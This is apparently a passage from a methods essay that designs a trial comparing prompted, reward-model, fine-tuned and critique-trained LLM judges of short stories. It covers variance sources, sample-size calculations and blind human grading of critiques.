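A better trial would start with one open model and give every version of it the same human data. The trained versions would be trained on the data, while the prompted version would get it as worked examples or as a rubric tuned on the labels.

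| Version of the model | How it uses the human data |
|---|---|
| Prompted judge without data | Not at all |
| Prompted judge with data | Examples with critiques, or a tuned rubric, in the prompt |
| Reweighted judge | Labels set the weights on fixed attribute comparisons |
| Scalar reward model | Bradley-Terry training on the labels |
| Fine-tuned judge | Training to write the correct verdict |
| Trained critic | Training on both verdicts and critiques |

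The main comparison is between the trained critic and the prompted judge with data. Comparing the critic with the fine-tuned judge shows what the critiques added, and comparing the fine-tuned judge with the scalar model shows whether writing the verdict as text helps. The same test should include the strongest commercial model as an outside reference, because a developer can buy it. It isn't part of the controlled comparison because it has a different base model.

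The trial should cover several amounts of data, such as 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 40,000 labels, because *JudgeProfile*'s results suggest that the winner will depend on the amount. When the trial compares critiques with labels alone, it should give each version the same hours of readers' time rather than the same number of pairs. By the estimates above, 1,000 pairs with critiques would take as long as about 2,100 pairs with only a label.

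Some genres and some readers should appear only in the test. For example, a critic trained on science fiction and romance could be tested on ghost stories judged by readers whose labels were not used in training. Pairs that share a story or a writing prompt should all go into the same set, either training or test. The pairs should include every combination of human and machine writing, with each kind winning about half of the mixed pairs, so that recognising machine prose doesn't help the critic predict the winner.

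Testing consistency requires repeated verdicts, but only on some of the pairs. Each judge could compare 200 pairs in both orders and under three wordings of the instructions, with five runs of each combination. That makes 30 verdicts per pair, or 6,000 per judge. Five retrained copies of a fine-tuned judge would require 30,000. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt so that the platform doesn't return a stored answer.

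The prompted judge with data also needs five versions, each with a different selection of examples or a separately tuned rubric. The choice of examples is its equivalent of a training seed, so varying only the trained models' seeds would make the prompted judge look more consistent than it is. A scalar reward model needs far fewer passes. One more wording should change the task from judging style to judging plot, to check that the other judges follow their instructions.

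### Separating the sources of variation

Suppose a fine-tuned judge reads the shopping-list stories many times. The table shows how often it picks story A with two training seeds and two wordings.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Wording 2 | 80% | 40% |

Overall, it picks story A 70% of the time, so a single verdict, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This total splits into parts:

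- **Runs.** Within one cell, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.24 for the four cells. The average is 0.16.
- **Seeds.** Seed 1 averages 90% and seed 2 averages 50%. Each is 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance is 0.04.
- **Wordings.** The two wordings average 80% and 60%, which gives 0.01.

The parts add up to 0.21. About 76% of the variation on this pair comes from reruns, 19% from retraining and 5% from the wording. Extra runs would average out the rerun variation, but only more trained copies or more wordings would reduce the rest. A few runs per cell give only rough percentages, and some of the apparent difference between seeds will be run noise. A mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method, corrects for this and can include the order of the stories as another factor.

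Repeating the calculation for every pair and averaging the results gives the judge's consistency profile. The overall share of verdicts for story A also varies from pair to pair, which is desirable because a judge should give different verdicts on different stories. A judge that picked story A 70% of the time in every pair, regardless of the stories or their order in the prompt, would show no such variation.

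Splitting the variation in readers' labels the same way requires several readers per pair, perhaps five, with some of them labeling a few pairs twice.

For average accuracy, the same sources matter in different proportions. If there are I pairs, S seeds, W wordings, N readers and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²_pair / I + σ²_seed / S + σ²_wording / W + σ²_reader / N + σ²_run / (I × S × W × R)

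The formula leaves out combined effects, such as a seed that does well only on comedies. Run noise matters least here because the formula divides it by the largest number. Labeling more pairs doesn't average out the tastes that three readers share, so three readers are too few.

Ayyagari found this pattern in model rankings. The study resampled Arena-Hard's prompts 20,000 times to see which neighbouring models in a ranking of ten could be reliably separated. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the limited number of prompts alone left six of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved. Run noise alone left three unresolved, and both together still left six. In each of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding run noise left at most one more pair unresolved. A trial of accuracy should therefore add more story pairs before more runs.

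Changing the random seed has little effect on average accuracy in familiar genres. At 70% accuracy, 780 pairs give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If retrained copies vary by 0.8 points, the standard error rises to 1.8 points when one copy is tested and 1.7 when five are. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate copies can still disagree about individual texts, so comparing their results pair by pair can show a large seed effect that doesn't appear in the average.

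### How many pairs the test needs

When two judges read the same pairs, only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right help to separate them. Suppose this happens on 25% of pairs, with the trained critic right on 15% and the prompted judge on 10%. The critic's accuracy is then 5 points higher. With d as the share of such pairs and δ as the difference in accuracy, the number of pairs needed is

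n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, n = (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 780 pairs. If the judges read different pairs and had accuracies of 70% and 75%, each would need about 1,250.

Smaller differences take far more pairs to detect. With the same 25% disagreement, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,900 pairs, almost twice as many as LitBench's test set contains. To detect a 5-point difference in each genre separately, a trial needs 780 pairs per genre.

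These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. LitBench's 2,480 test pairs contain only 3,543 stories, so many stories appear in more than one pair, and a judge that misreads one may get several pairs wrong. If each writing prompt supplies m pairs and the judges' results on them have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 780 pairs to about 1,000.

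Having five readers judge each of 780 pairs would take about 290 hours at the reading speed assumed above. Researchers could then compare how often the judge agrees with a reader to how often another reader does, which is a fairer benchmark than a majority vote. They should also name the main comparison before they see any results, because six versions of the model allow 15 comparisons, and at a 5% false-alarm rate one may well look significant by chance.

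### Having people grade the critiques

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of critiques, so people need to grade the critiques separately. In the trial, editors who did not help write the training data should read both stories and record their own preference before they see a critique. They would then compare two critiques without knowing whether a prompted judge, a trained critic or another editor wrote each one. The human critiques serve as a control. All the critiques should have the same format and similar lengths, with spelling mistakes corrected because a typo could reveal a human writer.

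Both critiques in a comparison should favour the same story, sometimes the one the editor liked less. Otherwise editors may reward a critique just for agreeing with them. The editors should also mark each claim as true of the text, false, or a matter of taste. For example, "Story B explains the handwriting twice" can be checked against the text, but two careful editors can disagree about whether "the ending is sentimental". A critic that makes many false claims needs better training, while disputes over taste may only show that the editors differ. About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a 60–40 preference for one critic's work, with the same error rates as before.

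Editors can test whether a critic's advice is consistent by comparing its critiques from two separate runs on the same pair and marking whether they agree, differ only in emphasis, or contradict each other.

The critiques should also help writers improve their stories. Each writer would revise a draft after reading one critique, except for a control group, who would revise without one because a second attempt may improve a story by itself. All the critics would comment on the same drafts, so that no critic gets drafts that are easier to improve. New readers would then choose between the original and the revision without knowing which was which.
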